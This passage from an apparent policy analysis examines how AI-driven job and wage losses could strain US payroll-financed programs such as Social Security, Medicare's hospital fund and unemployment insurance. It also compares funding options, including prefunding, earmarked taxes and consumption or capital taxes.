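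CBO's published ranges describe ordinary variation. In February 2026 it gave a two-thirds chance that unemployment that year would be between 3.9 and 5.4 percent, so one year in three should fall outside such a range. The same slides give no comparable range for unemployment in 2036.

### Scenarios and warnings

Dynan and colleagues set out four scenarios for the next 30 years but don't assign them probabilities, writing that estimating their likelihood seems "exceedingly difficult". The effects in each scenario come on top of what CBO already assumes. In the two mildest, productivity grows 0.5 percentage points a year faster and nobody loses work permanently, although in one of them all the extra income goes to the richest fifth of people. The third adds job losses that raise unemployment and lower labor force participation by 1 point each. In the most severe, productivity grows 1 point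 a year faster, unemployment rises by 2 points, participation falls by 4 points, and owners of capital receive all the gains.

The paper describes the most severe case as 6 percent fewer workers, which seems to be the sum of the two changes. Starting from CBO's rates for the mid-2030s, the same changes would leave about 8 percent fewer people employed. The loss would be larger than 6 percent because participation is a share of all adults, and only about 62 percent of adults are in the labor force.

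Dynan and colleagues also list outcomes they did not model. AI might have little net effect, since output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years despite several major new technologies. It might help less-skilled workers most and narrow inequality, or make people rich enough to choose more leisure. All of these are milder than their severe case. They assume that job losses come at a moderate pace and did not model anything faster.

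Consultants and AI companies have published more alarming numbers. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that roughly 11 million US workers in declining occupations, about one worker in 15, may need to move to new jobs over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending on how quickly employers automate and how that affects demand for labor. McKinsey also thinks the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. More than 70 percent of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly in office support, retail and transport.

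Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, set out three levels of disruption in September 2026. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that this could happen within four years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a more severe warning in May 2025, telling the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years.

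| Source | Effect on work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CBO | Unemployment returns to 4.2% | By 2032 |
| Social Security Trustees, high-cost | Unemployment peaks at 6.6%, then 5.5% | 2028, then from 2033 |
| Dynan and colleagues, severe scenario | Unemployment 2 points higher, participation 4 points lower | Over 30 years |
| Ramírez and colleagues | 6 to 16 million workers may need new jobs | Next decade |
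| Anthropic, reported by Jassem | One in five white-collar jobs could go | Four years |
| Amodei | Unemployment of 10 to 20% | By mid-2030 |

The rows measure different things, but the gap between them is large. In a labor force of about 170 million, 20 percent unemployment means 34 million people out of work, and 4.2 percent means about 7 million. Plausible differences in birth or death rates could not produce such a wide gap between two projections of the number of pensioners in 2030.

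Heads of AI companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful, and Amodei gave his figure in an interview, without a published calculation. But they also know more than outsiders about what their next systems can do, whereas most official projections start from trends that formed before those systems existed. A government can't determine from these differences which row to believe.

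### The evidence on employment so far

The newest evidence that AI affects jobs concerns people whom employers did not hire. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. The researchers estimated that if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, there would be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs today. There are about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

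An occupation can shrink a good deal without layoffs. If careers last about 45 years and workers are spread evenly over all ages, about 2.2 percent retire each year. A loss of 700,000 jobs from about 32.6 million is roughly 0.6 percent a year, so employers could have cut those jobs just by replacing fewer of the people who left. Losing one in five jobs in four years is a fall of more than 5 percent a year, which would require layoffs even if employers hired nobody.

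The estimate of 1.5 million depends heavily on the trend. The researchers name two other possible causes of the decline, higher interest rates and the reversal of very heavy hiring during the pandemic. The timing does not help separate these causes from AI, because the decline began in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and about a year after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates. The strong growth of other employment counts against a general slump, but rising rates could have hit technology and finance harder than hospitals or schools.

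Job postings point more directly to AI. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average for 2021 to 2026, while the share across the broader economy barely changed. The fall is modest, and the comparison period includes the hiring boom after the pandemic.

*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers, identifies a low hiring rate as a major cause of young graduates' trouble finding work. AI could be one reason hiring is low, along with interest rates and uncertainty.

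Other studies find no loss of jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Claude to do to measure where workers actually use AI. Its difference-in-differences method subtracts the change after 2023 in other occupations from the change in heavily exposed ones, which cancels out anything that affected all occupations equally.

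They found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth. They estimated the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, so the decline probably means that pay was several percent below its expected path, not that yearly raises were slightly smaller. The lowest-paid quarter of workers lost the most, at 10.7 percent, and top earners had no significant loss.

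These results are hard to reconcile with a loss of white-collar jobs, since they show harm to the pay of low-wage workers. Part of the reason is that Edlich and Slok compare occupations with one another, while the Burning Glass researchers compare white-collar work with its own past. If AI reduced hiring in every office occupation at once, the first method could miss some of the decline. Researchers using the second could mistake the end of a boom for an effect of AI. Claude's users may also differ from users of other systems.

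Productivity figures do not yet show a large effect. If firms were producing the same output with many fewer people, total factor productivity should be rising quickly. Luck finds in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that slower growth in labor input is enough to explain the whole recent pickup in measured productivity. A Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Heavy spending on data centers may be hiding some gains, because it counts as added capital before it produces much output. The figures also stop early in 2026, before the newest systems could have had much effect.

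The evidence suggests that AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations and may have lowered pay in others, but it does not show a fall in total employment.

### What to project, what to imagine and what to watch

Governments can still project much of what they need without forecasting AI. They can estimate the size and age of the population, the number of people who will reach retirement each year, and the number now working in each occupation as reliably as the number of pensioners in 2060. They also know the legal rules that determine tax revenue and benefits at a given level of wages. From this information, a labor ministry can estimate how quickly each occupation could shrink through retirement alone, and therefore how large a fall in demand would start to cause layoffs.

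For any date more than a few years away, projections should use scenarios for what AI will be able to do, how fast employers will adopt it, what new work will appear, and how output will be divided between workers and owners. They should also use scenarios for total employment and average pay, which depend on all four. A useful set includes at least one scenario outside the range of past variation and at least one in which change is fast. Most published official ranges contain neither. A gradual loss of 6 percent of workers over 30 years would call for different programs than a loss of a fifth of white-collar jobs in four years, because the gradual loss leaves time for people to retire and for students to choose other careers.

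Governments have to watch the early signs of job disruption as they happen. Hiring of people under 25, the entry-level share of job postings, and pay in occupations that use AI heavily would probably change before the unemployment rate does. Total wages would show whether a local problem had become national. A government should decide in advance how many bad years in these figures it will accept before acting.

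Official statistics are not yet well suited to projecting AI's effect on jobs. Monroe (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, maps what existing federal data can show about AI in US workplaces. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* notes that standard data can miss jobs that emerge from new technologies. A government's statistics could therefore show old jobs disappearing well before they showed new ones, leading it to overestimate net job losses for some years.

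## What a fall in labor income would do to payroll-financed programs

Economists disagree about whether AI will reduce total pay, but analysts can still estimate how a fall would affect payroll-financed programs. The effect depends on whether the economy loses jobs, workers earn less, or pay grows more slowly than output.

### What the payroll tax reaches

The Social Security Trustees derive taxable payroll from GDP in several steps, each of which shrinks the base. Out of every $100 of GDP in 2025, about $58 went to labor. Roughly $10 of that was employer health insurance and other benefits not subject to payroll tax. Another $7 or so either went to people outside the program, such as some state and local government employees, or was excluded because of differences in definition. About $7 more was pay above the cap on taxable earnings. That left $34 subject to the tax.

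The other $42, which includes profits, rent and interest, is not subject to payroll tax. *Social Security and the Vanishing Paycheck*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, argues that Social Security was never designed to tax dividends, business income or capital gains. It puts employee compensation at 51.9 percent of national income in 2024, down from the mid-to-high 50s in the postwar decades. That share is lower than the $58 above mainly because it leaves out the self-employed.

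Because of the cap on taxable pay, the loss of revenue depends on whose pay disappears. Social Security collects $6,200 a year on a $50,000 salary, counting the employer's half of the tax, and $22,878 on a $400,000 salary. If $1 million of pay disappears because $50,000 jobs are eliminated, the program loses $124,000, compared with about $57,000 if the jobs paid $400,000.

Unlike Social Security, Medicare's hospital insurance fund would lose more per dollar of lost pay if the pay came from high earners. According to the Social Security and Medicare Trustees, its 2.9 percent payroll tax has no cap, and individuals pay another 0.9 percent on earnings over $200,000. Losing the same $1 million in pay would cost the hospital fund $29,000 in the lower-paid jobs and $33,500 in the higher-paid ones. Social Security would lose less per dollar of lost pay if AI mainly replaced well-paid office workers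 than if it replaced clerks and drivers.

### Fewer jobs, lower pay, or a smaller share

When jobs disappear, payroll tax revenue falls at once, but spending does not. Spending may even rise, because some older workers who lose their jobs will claim a pension at 62. Dynan and colleagues point out that people who go without work for several years would later receive smaller pensions, but these savings are smaller than the lost revenue and come decades later.

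If someone who would have earned $5,000 a month for 35 years, measured at today's wage level, has no earnings for five of them, the program loses 14 percent of that person's contributions. The average monthly earnings used in the pension formula fall to $4,286, and under the 2026 formula the monthly pension falls from $2,346 to $2,117, or 10 percent. The pension falls by less than the contributions because the formula replaces a larger share of the first dollars earned than of the last.

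New pensions also follow the average wage of people who still have jobs. If the lowest-paid workers lose their jobs first, that average rises, and new retirees' pensions rise with it while taxable payroll shrinks.

When pay falls and jobs remain, revenue drops by the same amount, but new pensions fall too. The formula scales most of a worker's past earnings to the average wage in the year the worker turns 60, so a 10 percent drop in the average wage would cut first pensions by about 10 percent for nearly everyone who turns 60 that year or later. People who turned 60 a year earlier would keep the higher amount, so two workers with the same career, born a year apart, could receive pensions that differ by 10 percent for life.

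A fall in pay would not change pensions already being paid, so the cost rate would jump and then recover slowly, as with the Trustees' 2025 labor-share revision. If the effect they estimated for that revision scales proportionally, a permanent 10 percent fall in pay would worsen the 75-year balance by only about 0.5 percent of payroll.

A falling labor share in a growing economy is harder to see, because nobody has to lose a job or take a pay cut. Output might grow 3 percent a year after inflation while real pay stays flat. Payroll tax revenue would still rise with prices, but Social Security relies on wages growing faster than prices to make existing pensions cheaper relative to payroll. By the Trustees' rule of thumb, 75 years without real wage growth would worsen the program's balance by roughly 2 percent of payroll, though that extends the rule beyond the range they tested.

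The distribution of pay also affects payroll tax revenue. Dynan and colleagues note that if income shifts toward the top fifth of people, payroll tax revenue falls because more earnings lie above the cap, while personal income tax revenue rises because income tax rates are progressive. The trust funds would therefore lose revenue even though the Treasury's income tax receipts rose.

### A 10 percent fall in taxable payroll

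For 2026, the Social Security Trustees project a taxable payroll of about $11.04 trillion. They expect the program to collect $1,426 billion apart from interest, an income rate of 12.91 percent of payroll, and to spend $1,697 billion, a cost rate of 15.37 percent.

Suppose taxable payroll were 10 percent lower and benefits stayed the same:

new cost rate = 15.37 ÷ 0.90 = 17.1 percent

If payroll fell 10 percent, the payroll tax would bring in $137 billion less, and the yearly gap would grow 50 percent, from $271 billion to $408 billion. The income tax that pensioners pay on their benefits would stay the same as payroll shrank, so the income rate would edge up to 13.0 percent.

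The table below shows the effect on the depletion date, calculated from the yearly figures in the Social Security Trustees' *Operations of the Combined OASI and DI Trust Funds, in Current Dollars* (2026). It assumes that payroll moves 10 percent away from its projected path in January 2027 and stays there. It leaves benefits as projected and adjusts the interest on the reserves. The last column shows the Trustees' high-cost path.

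| Combined reserves at year end, $ billion | As projected | Payroll 10% lower | Payroll 10% higher | Trustees' high-cost path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2,358 | 2,358 | 2,358 | 2,328 |
| 2027 | 2,102 | 1,958 | 2,246 | 1,973 |
| 2028 | 1,835 | 1,535 | 2,136 | 1,584 |
| 2029 | 1,549 | 1,078 | 2,019 | 1,149 |
| 2030 | 1,240 | 586 | 1,895 | 673 |
| 2031 | 912 | 57 | 1,767 | 155 |
| Reserves run out | 2034 | Early 2032 | Late 2030s | 2032 |

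The combined reserves would run out about two and a half years sooner than projected. Income would then cover about 75 percent of scheduled benefits, compared with 83 percent in the Trustees' projection for 2034. By a rougher calculation, the retirement fund would run out around the middle of 2031 instead of late 2032, leaving Congress about four and a half years to act instead of six.

The high-cost path produces nearly the same result as a 10 percent fall in labor income. Its revenue is 11 percent below the intermediate projection by 2031, partly because it assumes lower inflation, and 74 percent of benefits are payable at depletion. The Trustees consider an outcome that bad unlikely, but the path reaches it with unemployment never rising above 6.6 percent.

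A smaller version of this shock has already happened. Between 2008 and 2010, Social Security's income apart from interest fell by 4 percent while its cost rose by 14 percent, turning a surplus of $64 billion into a deficit of $49 billion. Benefits were still paid in full because the program entered 2009 with enough reserves to cover about three and a half years of cost. At the start of 2027, the reserves will cover about 16 months of cost.

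Medicare's hospital fund has less room to absorb a loss of income. In 2025 it took in $18 billion more than it spent, and payroll taxes supplied $403 billion of its $462 billion in income. A 10 percent fall in taxed pay would reduce its income by about $40 billion a year, turning that surplus into a deficit of about $22 billion. Hospital costs would not fall with wages, and the fund's reserves equal about seven months of spending.

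The part of Medicare that covers doctors' bills and prescription drugs would not run out of money in the same shock, because its premiums and its payment from the Treasury change every year to match expected costs. The fall in wages would instead reduce the Treasury's income tax revenue.

Job losses would reduce unemployment insurance's revenue and increase its spending. Employers finance the program through payroll taxes, and a laid-off worker typically receives about half of their former wage, up to a limit, for 26 weeks. The program would need to draw on reserves or borrow in the first months of a shock, whereas a pension fund would have years to adjust.

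### Payroll and GDP as measures

If output per worker rises and employment holds steady, Social Security gains only to the extent that pay rises too. The table applies several such changes to the 2026 figures, again with benefits unchanged.

| | Taxable payroll | Cost rate | Yearly gap | Cost as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As projected | $11.0 trillion | 15.4% | $271 billion | 5.3% |
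| Output 10% higher, payroll 10% higher | $12.1 trillion | 14.0% | $134 billion | 4.8% |
| Output 10% higher, payroll unchanged | $11.0 trillion | 15.4% | $271 billion | 4.8% |
| Output unchanged, payroll 10% lower | $9.9 trillion | 17.1% | $408 billion | 5.3% |
| Output 10% higher, payroll 10% lower | $9.9 trillion | 17.1% | $408 billion | 4.8% |

If employment holds steady and pay rises as much as productivity, the gap halves at first. The gain then shrinks, because each year's new pensions reflect the higher wages. If pay does not rise at all, the gap stays the same, even though the country is 10 percent richer.

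The Social Security Trustees publish the program's finances both ways and describe the GDP figures as an additional perspective. One converts into the other:

cost as a share of GDP = cost rate × (taxable payroll ÷ GDP)

The cost rate is the tax rate on wages that would pay for the pensions, while cost as a share of GDP is the portion of the country's output that goes to pensioners. The two measures rise by similar amounts in the Trustees' projection because taxable payroll stays near a third of GDP throughout. From 2026 to 2100, cost rises by about 30 percent relative to payroll and about 26 percent relative to GDP. The gap arises mostly because untaxed employee benefits make up a growing share of compensation.

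The last row of the table shows how AI could push the two measures in opposite directions. Pensions would take a smaller share of national output, so the country could more easily afford them. But the program's tax income already falls short of their cost, and the gap would widen by $137 billion a year. Someone looking only at GDP would miss this shortfall, and someone looking only at payroll might conclude that the country could no longer support its retirees.

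GDP is the better measure for judging whether benefits are affordable, but predicting when the law will cut them requires comparing costs with payroll, because Social Security has no claim on the rest of GDP.

### What AI would do to the wider budget

Most of the 2026 studies cover the whole federal budget, which draws on profits as well as wages. Dynan and colleagues estimated federal debt after 30 years in each of their scenarios, assuming no change in policy. They started from CBO's projection, in which debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent.

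| Extra productivity growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| None (CBO projection) | n/a | 175 |
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136 |
| 0.5 points | Workers and owners in the top fifth | 126 |
| 1 point, with 6% fewer workers | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 126 |
| 1 point, with 6% fewer workers | Workers and owners in the top fifth | 81 |

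Doubling the growth rate does not lower the debt if all the gains go to capital, because the tax system takes a smaller share of capital income. Dynan and colleagues put the average tax rate on the extra capital income at about 15 percent, compared with 25.9 percent for all income of the top fifth. Their rate is an approximation that averages two rates, about 10 percent on new investments that only just break even and 28 percent on other gains, and then lowers the result to account for evasion.

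Their estimates are also more optimistic about the budget than they appear. In the mildest scenario, debt ends up 39 points lower, but only 2 of those points come from extra revenue. Thirty come from spending growing more slowly than GDP, partly because existing pensions rise only with prices while everyone else gets richer. Dynan and colleagues ask whether most people would accept retirees falling far behind workers, and they leave that choice to policymakers. If Congress raised pensions to keep up, the reduction in debt would be smaller.

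The Brookings Institution published a ten-year estimate in July. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, simulated an ordinary productivity boom, one that disrupts the labor market, one that mainly improves health, and a combination. A once-in-a-generation boom could reduce the annual deficit by about 5 percentage points of GDP by 2036, to roughly 2 percent. They also identified five effects of AI that could together take back more than half of the gain:

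- people live longer and draw old-age benefits for more years
- displaced workers claim income support
- income moves from wages to more lightly taxed capital
- interest rates rise, and with them the cost of the debt
- an AI arms race raises defense spending

Longer lives would weaken Social Security directly by raising its costs, and lower wages would do so by reducing its revenue. Harris and colleagues found that GDP growth mattered far more than any other variable, so the reliability of their result depends on the size of the boom they assumed.

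The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, estimated how AI could affect federal revenue in 2030. In its fast scenario, the labor share falls and GDP grows by 3.3 percent a year, compared with an average of 1.8 percent in CBO's February outlook, according to Third Way. Federal revenue is $216 billion higher in that scenario, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*. In a scenario with only a slow boost to growth, revenue hardly changes.

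The $216 billion is about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit CBO expects for 2030. It is also less than the $353 billion gap the Trustees project for Social Security that year, and the law would direct very little of the $216 billion to the trust funds. Axios quotes John Iselin of the Yale team, who thinks the government would be "leaving a lot of revenue on the table" unless it changed how it taxes capital income.

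An earlier Yale report added the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs. Angelo (2026), in *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis*, reports that labor productivity growth of 2.5 percent a year, the median expectation of surveyed economists for 2025 to 2030, would eventually shrink the debt relative to GDP if federal spending held steady. The researchers then assumed that the government would spend either $42,400 on each displaced worker, as it does per retiree, or $5,500, as it does per unemployed worker. In both cases, debt would grow less than without AI but would still rise above its current level.

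In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Price and Suresh (2026) simulated more extreme cases. In one, AI displaces all human labor. In the other, a transition, it displaces 10 percent of the workforce. Price and Suresh varied whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost.

They found federal revenue highly vulnerable to AI that replaces workers. Even if displaced workers found new jobs at similar pay, the government would lose as much revenue while they searched as it does in a recession. If AI companies had monopoly power, most of the lost wages would become profit, but the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double to replace the taxes on those wages. If companies sold AI at cost, there would be little profit to tax, and falling prices could reduce revenue further.

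Price and Suresh note that individual and payroll taxes supplied 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024. That figure overstates how much the government depends on pay, since individual taxes also fall on dividends, capital gains and business income. Social Security depends on pay more heavily, for 91 percent of its revenue, and its dependence is easier to measure.

Falling prices would particularly harm Social Security because it raises pensions when prices rise but does not cut them when prices fall. If AI lowered all wages and prices by 10 percent, workers could buy as much as before, and the Treasury's revenue and bills would both shrink. But existing pensions would stay at their old dollar amounts, so the cost rate would still jump to about 17 percent.

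### The case that the tax base is safe

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants faster adoption of AI, considers the worry about tax revenue overstated. Its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* starts from a labor share of 57 percent and federal revenue of $4.7 trillion, and calculates that the share would have to fall to about 52 percent within a single year before revenue fell at all. The share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percentage points a year over the past 73 years. For revenue to stay below its starting level, the share would have to keep falling every year, to about 21 percent by the tenth.

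The calculation is simple enough to reproduce:

revenue = GDP × (average tax share − tax rate on labor × fall in labor share)

ITIF uses about 17 percent for both the average tax share and the tax rate on labor. Revenue therefore stays level if the labor share falls by g ÷ (1 + g), where g is nominal GDP growth. With growth of 4.4 percent, the break-even fall is 4.2 percentage points. ITIF's figure is 5 because it tested whole points.

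The result holds up well as an answer to its own question. The formula even works against ITIF's conclusion, since it adds no tax on the profits that replace the lost wages. ITIF also argues that displaced workers usually move into new occupations, as they did after earlier waves of technology. If that happens with AI, the payroll tax base would be fairly safe too.

But ITIF compares revenue with the previous year's revenue, while a pension program's finances depend on how revenue compares with benefits, which grow every year. The Trustees project that Social Security's cost will rise by 6 percent in 2027 and by an average of 5 percent a year from 2026 to 2033. If revenue stayed level, the program would be much worse off each year.

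Suppose the labor share falls by a smaller amount in 2027, from 57 to 55 percent, while nominal GDP grows by 4.4 percent and taxable payroll falls in proportion as a share of GDP. By ITIF's formula, total federal revenue rises by about $0.1 trillion. But taxable payroll rises by only 0.7 percent, so Social Security collects about $10 billion more in payroll tax while its cost rises by $102 billion. Its yearly gap widens from $271 billion to about $360 billion, compared with the $319 billion that the Trustees project for 2027.

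Growth in other federal revenue would not help Social Security, because the program has its own tax and no automatic claim on the rest of the budget. Franklin Roosevelt wanted a dedicated payroll tax so that, as he explained in 1941, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program" (quoted by INET). The tax has protected pensions from competing claims on the budget, but it also ties them to wages below the taxable cap.

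The Trustees' projection also needs more than a stable labor share, because it assumes that the share will recover by 2035.

ITIF's test is least able to detect a gradual decline in the labor share. If the share fell by one point a year for five years, from 57 to 52 percent, total federal revenue would still rise every year. That decline would be ten times as fast as the historical one, and it may never happen. But after five years, taxable payroll would be about 9 percent lower than with a constant share, almost as large a drop as the 10 percent shock that brings depletion forward to early 2032.

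## Ways to fund a transition

If AI sharply reduced the demand for workers, payroll taxes would bring in less just as more people needed support. Governments have four main ways to cover such a gap:

- Prefunding: the government collects money before the costs arise and invests it.
- Earmarked taxes: the law reserves the revenue from one tax for one program.
- A broader tax base: the government taxes income or spending that payroll taxes miss, such as profits or consumption.
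- Borrowing: the government sells bonds when the shock comes, and later taxpayers repay them.

Governments often combine funding methods. After 1983, Social Security's earmarked payroll tax brought in more than the program spent, and the surplus was a form of prefunding. Economists still disagree about whether the prefunding worked.

### Did the United States save its surpluses?

A country can prepare for its future pensioners only by saving and investing more now so that its economy is larger later, because it can't store the food and clothing they will need. A pension fund therefore eases the burden on future workers only if it raises national saving, the combined saving of households, firms and governments.

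Social Security lent its surpluses to the Treasury. This reduced the Treasury's borrowing from the public and raised national saving if Congress left other taxes and spending alone, but not if Congress treated the money as room for tax cuts or new programs. The trust funds hold the same bonds in either case, so their balance doesn't show whether saving rose.

Since 1970 the government has reported a unified budget, which adds the trust funds to everything else. In 2003, for example, CBO projected a deficit of $361 billion that year in the rest of the budget, which a projected Social Security surplus of $162 billion would reduce to a headline figure of $199 billion. Nataraj and Shoven (2004), in *Has the Unified Budget Undermined the Federal Government Trust Funds?*, tested whether this way of counting encouraged Congress to spend more. Using data for 1949 to 2003, they estimated:

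balance of the rest of the budget = constant + β × trust fund surplus + other factors

If β is 0, Congress saved the surpluses. If it is −1, each dollar of surplus was matched by an extra dollar of deficit elsewhere in the budget, and the government saved nothing. They estimated −1.54, with a 95 percent range from −0.56 to −2.53. They found no significant relationship before 1970 and an estimate of about −2.5 after it. They concluded that the government had spent the nearly $3 trillion that all federal trust funds accumulated between 1985 and 2004, or returned it to taxpayers.

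An estimate of −2.5 is suspiciously large because it implies that Congress worsened the rest of the budget by $2.50 for each extra dollar of surplus. The estimate more likely reflects the 1980s, when tax cuts and a defense buildup widened the general deficit while payroll tax increases already in law produced surpluses. With only one large trust fund buildup in the data, a regression can't easily separate these two explanations. Munnell (2005), in *Are the Social Security Trust Funds Meaningful?*, reports critics' finding that such results change a great deal with the years and variables included.

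Munnell relied on the history of budget politics instead. Congress passed deficit-reduction packages in 1990, 1993 and 1997, and she saw no sign that the surpluses had made lawmakers try less hard to reduce deficits. She concluded that the trust funds probably raised national saving significantly before 2000. She was less confident about the years after, when large projected surpluses helped justify the 2001 tax cut.

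The surpluses could also have raised private saving. Payroll taxes fall heavily on people who save little, so if Congress used the surpluses to cut income taxes, it would have shifted money toward people who save more. Nataraj and Shoven estimated that each dollar of surplus raised personal saving by 56 to 66 cents, but only one of their two estimates was statistically significant, and they considered the evidence weak.

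According to the Concord Coalition's *History and Future of the Social Security Trust Fund*, Senator Moynihan, who had helped negotiate the 1983 Social Security reform, proposed cutting the payroll tax because the program's surpluses were not paying down the federal debt. Others proposed a "lockbox" or a constitutional rule to balance the budget without counting Social Security. Congress rejected the tax cut, and neither party's balanced-budget amendment passed.

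The surpluses probably raised saving in the 1990s, though by less than their full amount. This shortfall is discouraging for a fund against job losses, because such a fund would also grow in good years, when lawmakers most want to cut taxes.

### Canada's separately invested fund

The law already places Social Security outside the official budget, but politicians and reporters still quote the combined total. Munnell suggests also barring the trust funds from buying Treasury bonds, a rule Ireland adopted for its pension reserve. The government would then have to borrow from the public for its other programs, which would make the deficit harder to overlook.

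Since the late 1990s, the Canada Pension Plan has passed the money it does not need for current pensions to an independent board, which invests it in shares, bonds, property and infrastructure around the world. The board must seek the best return without undue risk. The federal government leaves the plan out of its own budget balance and cannot change the law governing the board without the consent of most provinces. The fund held about 714 billion Canadian dollars in March 2025.

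Some evidence suggests that separating pension funds from the rest of the budget matters. Nataraj and Shoven cite work by Bosworth and Burtless, who found that rich countries with unified budgets offset at least part of their pension surpluses, while American states, which keep their employees' pension funds apart from their budgets, did not.

The Canadian arrangement prevents ministers from spending the pension plan's cash, but it can't stop them from borrowing more because the country looks richer. Official comparisons of Canada's net public debt subtract the plan's assets, which makes the debt look smaller. Households may also save less when their contributions go up, so national saving may have risen by less than the value of the fund's assets. The fund's success also attracts claims on its money, such as the 2026 proposal to lower the contribution rate.

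If AI replaced workers and moved income from them to shareholders, a fund that owns shares, like Canada's, would have an advantage over one that holds only government bonds.

### Earmarked taxes and the right to benefits

INET reports that in 1941 Franklin Roosevelt conceded an adviser's economic case against the payroll tax but argued that contributions gave workers "a legal, moral, and political right to collect their pensions". The record largely supports him. Congress has never let Social Security miss a payment, and in 1981 the Senate unanimously condemned sudden cuts for early retirees. But the right is not absolute, since Congress trimmed benefits in 1983.

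Because a payroll tax depends on wages, it would raise the least money for displaced workers when they needed it most. It would also make people more expensive to employ. Dynan and colleagues calculate that abolishing payroll taxes would lower the cost of employing someone by roughly 15 percent, so raising them to pay for AI's effects would give employers another reason to automate.

A benefit earned through contributions also leaves out people who have never worked, so it would miss young people who can't get a first job because of AI.

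Congress could earmark a different tax. INET mentions a bill from Senators Sanders and Warren that would tax investment income for Social Security, though such income is more volatile than wages and easier to move. The tax would also weaken the link between what people pay in and what they get back. Raising the cap on taxable pay until it covers 90 percent of earnings would weaken that link too if workers earned no benefits on the extra tax. In that case, the change would close about 28 percent of the 75-year deficit, compared with about 22 percent if they did earn benefits.

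### Unemployment insurance as a test

The United States already saves for job losses. Each state taxes employers to pay for unemployment benefits and keeps the money in its own account at the Treasury. A smaller federal payroll tax pays for administration, loans to states and part of the extended benefits. It applies only to the first $7,000 of a worker's yearly pay, a limit that has not changed since 1983. Some states use the same limit for their own tax.

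The Department of Labor recommends that each state hold enough in reserve to pay about a year of unemployment benefits at recession levels, based on its three costliest years in roughly the past two decades. Most states fell short of this standard when the recession began in December 2007. Many had cut employers' taxes in the late 1990s, when their reserves looked ample. About three dozen states then borrowed from the federal government, and the loans peaked at more than $40 billion. Around 20 states fell short again at the start of 2020. About the same number borrowed during the pandemic, and the loans peaked at more than $50 billion, even though Congress paid for most of the extra benefits from the federal budget.

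The loans let states keep paying benefits, and federal law recovers the money by raising taxes on employers. If a state still owes money after about two years, the federal tax on its employers rises by 0.3 percent of the first $7,000 of each worker's wages, or $21 per worker, and by the same amount in each later year. Repayment is slow because the tax base is so small, and California still owed about $20 billion in 2025. After the 2007 recession, several states also saved money by paying regular benefits for fewer than the usual 26 weeks.

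Extended benefits were meant to lengthen support automatically when unemployment is high. The basic rule uses the insured unemployment rate, which is the share of covered workers drawing benefits. A state pays up to 13 more weeks when that rate is at least 5 percent and at least 20 percent above its average for the same period in the previous two years. States may also adopt a trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate, with a similar comparison.

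The comparison with earlier years causes trouble when jobs do not come back, as when the insured unemployment rate jumps from 2 to 6 percent and stays there.

| | Insured rate | Average of previous two years | Current rate as % of average | Extended benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 6% | 2% | 300% | On |
| Second year | 6% | 4% | 150% | On |
| Third year | 6% | 6% | 100% | Off |

The trigger for extended unemployment benefits generally requires a state's unemployment rate to be higher than in earlier years, so the benefits can end while unemployment is still high. After the 2007 recession, Congress let states compare with three earlier years instead of two, but by late summer 2012 the program had switched off everywhere, with national unemployment still about 8 percent. A separate emergency program, which Congress had to renew repeatedly, paid most of the additional benefits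 until the end of 2013. In 2020 the trigger worked faster because claims rose so steeply, but Congress still added its own larger programs within weeks. A trigger for AI-related job losses would have to respond to the level of unemployment or wages as well as to the change.

Unemployment insurance doesn't require workers to prove why their jobs disappeared, a feature worth copying. But Dynan and colleagues point out that workers whose occupations shrink for good may need more than six months to retrain, and that the program stops helping once they accept a job at lower pay. Longer benefits would help but would also reduce the urgency of looking for work. Wage insurance would help workers who take lower-paid jobs by temporarily paying part of the difference between their old and new wages. A federal version for older workers who lost jobs to foreign trade appears to have raised employment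 in the short run, but its authorization lapsed in 2022.

### Which taxes to change, and when

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that as AI takes over more work, the main tax should move from labor to consumption, and then to the capital of AI systems.

| Stage | Main tax | Policy toward AI |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Labor income | Build up public stakes in AI companies; strengthen consumption taxes |
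| Labor's share falls, people still consume most output | Consumption | Tax AI services sold to consumers; mostly leave hardware and robots untaxed |
| AI systems own and reinvest much of the output | Capital of AI systems | Tax computing hardware and robots directly |

The first shift follows from a limit on what labor taxes can raise. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI output, restates the limit as:

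maximum labor tax revenue ÷ GDP = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

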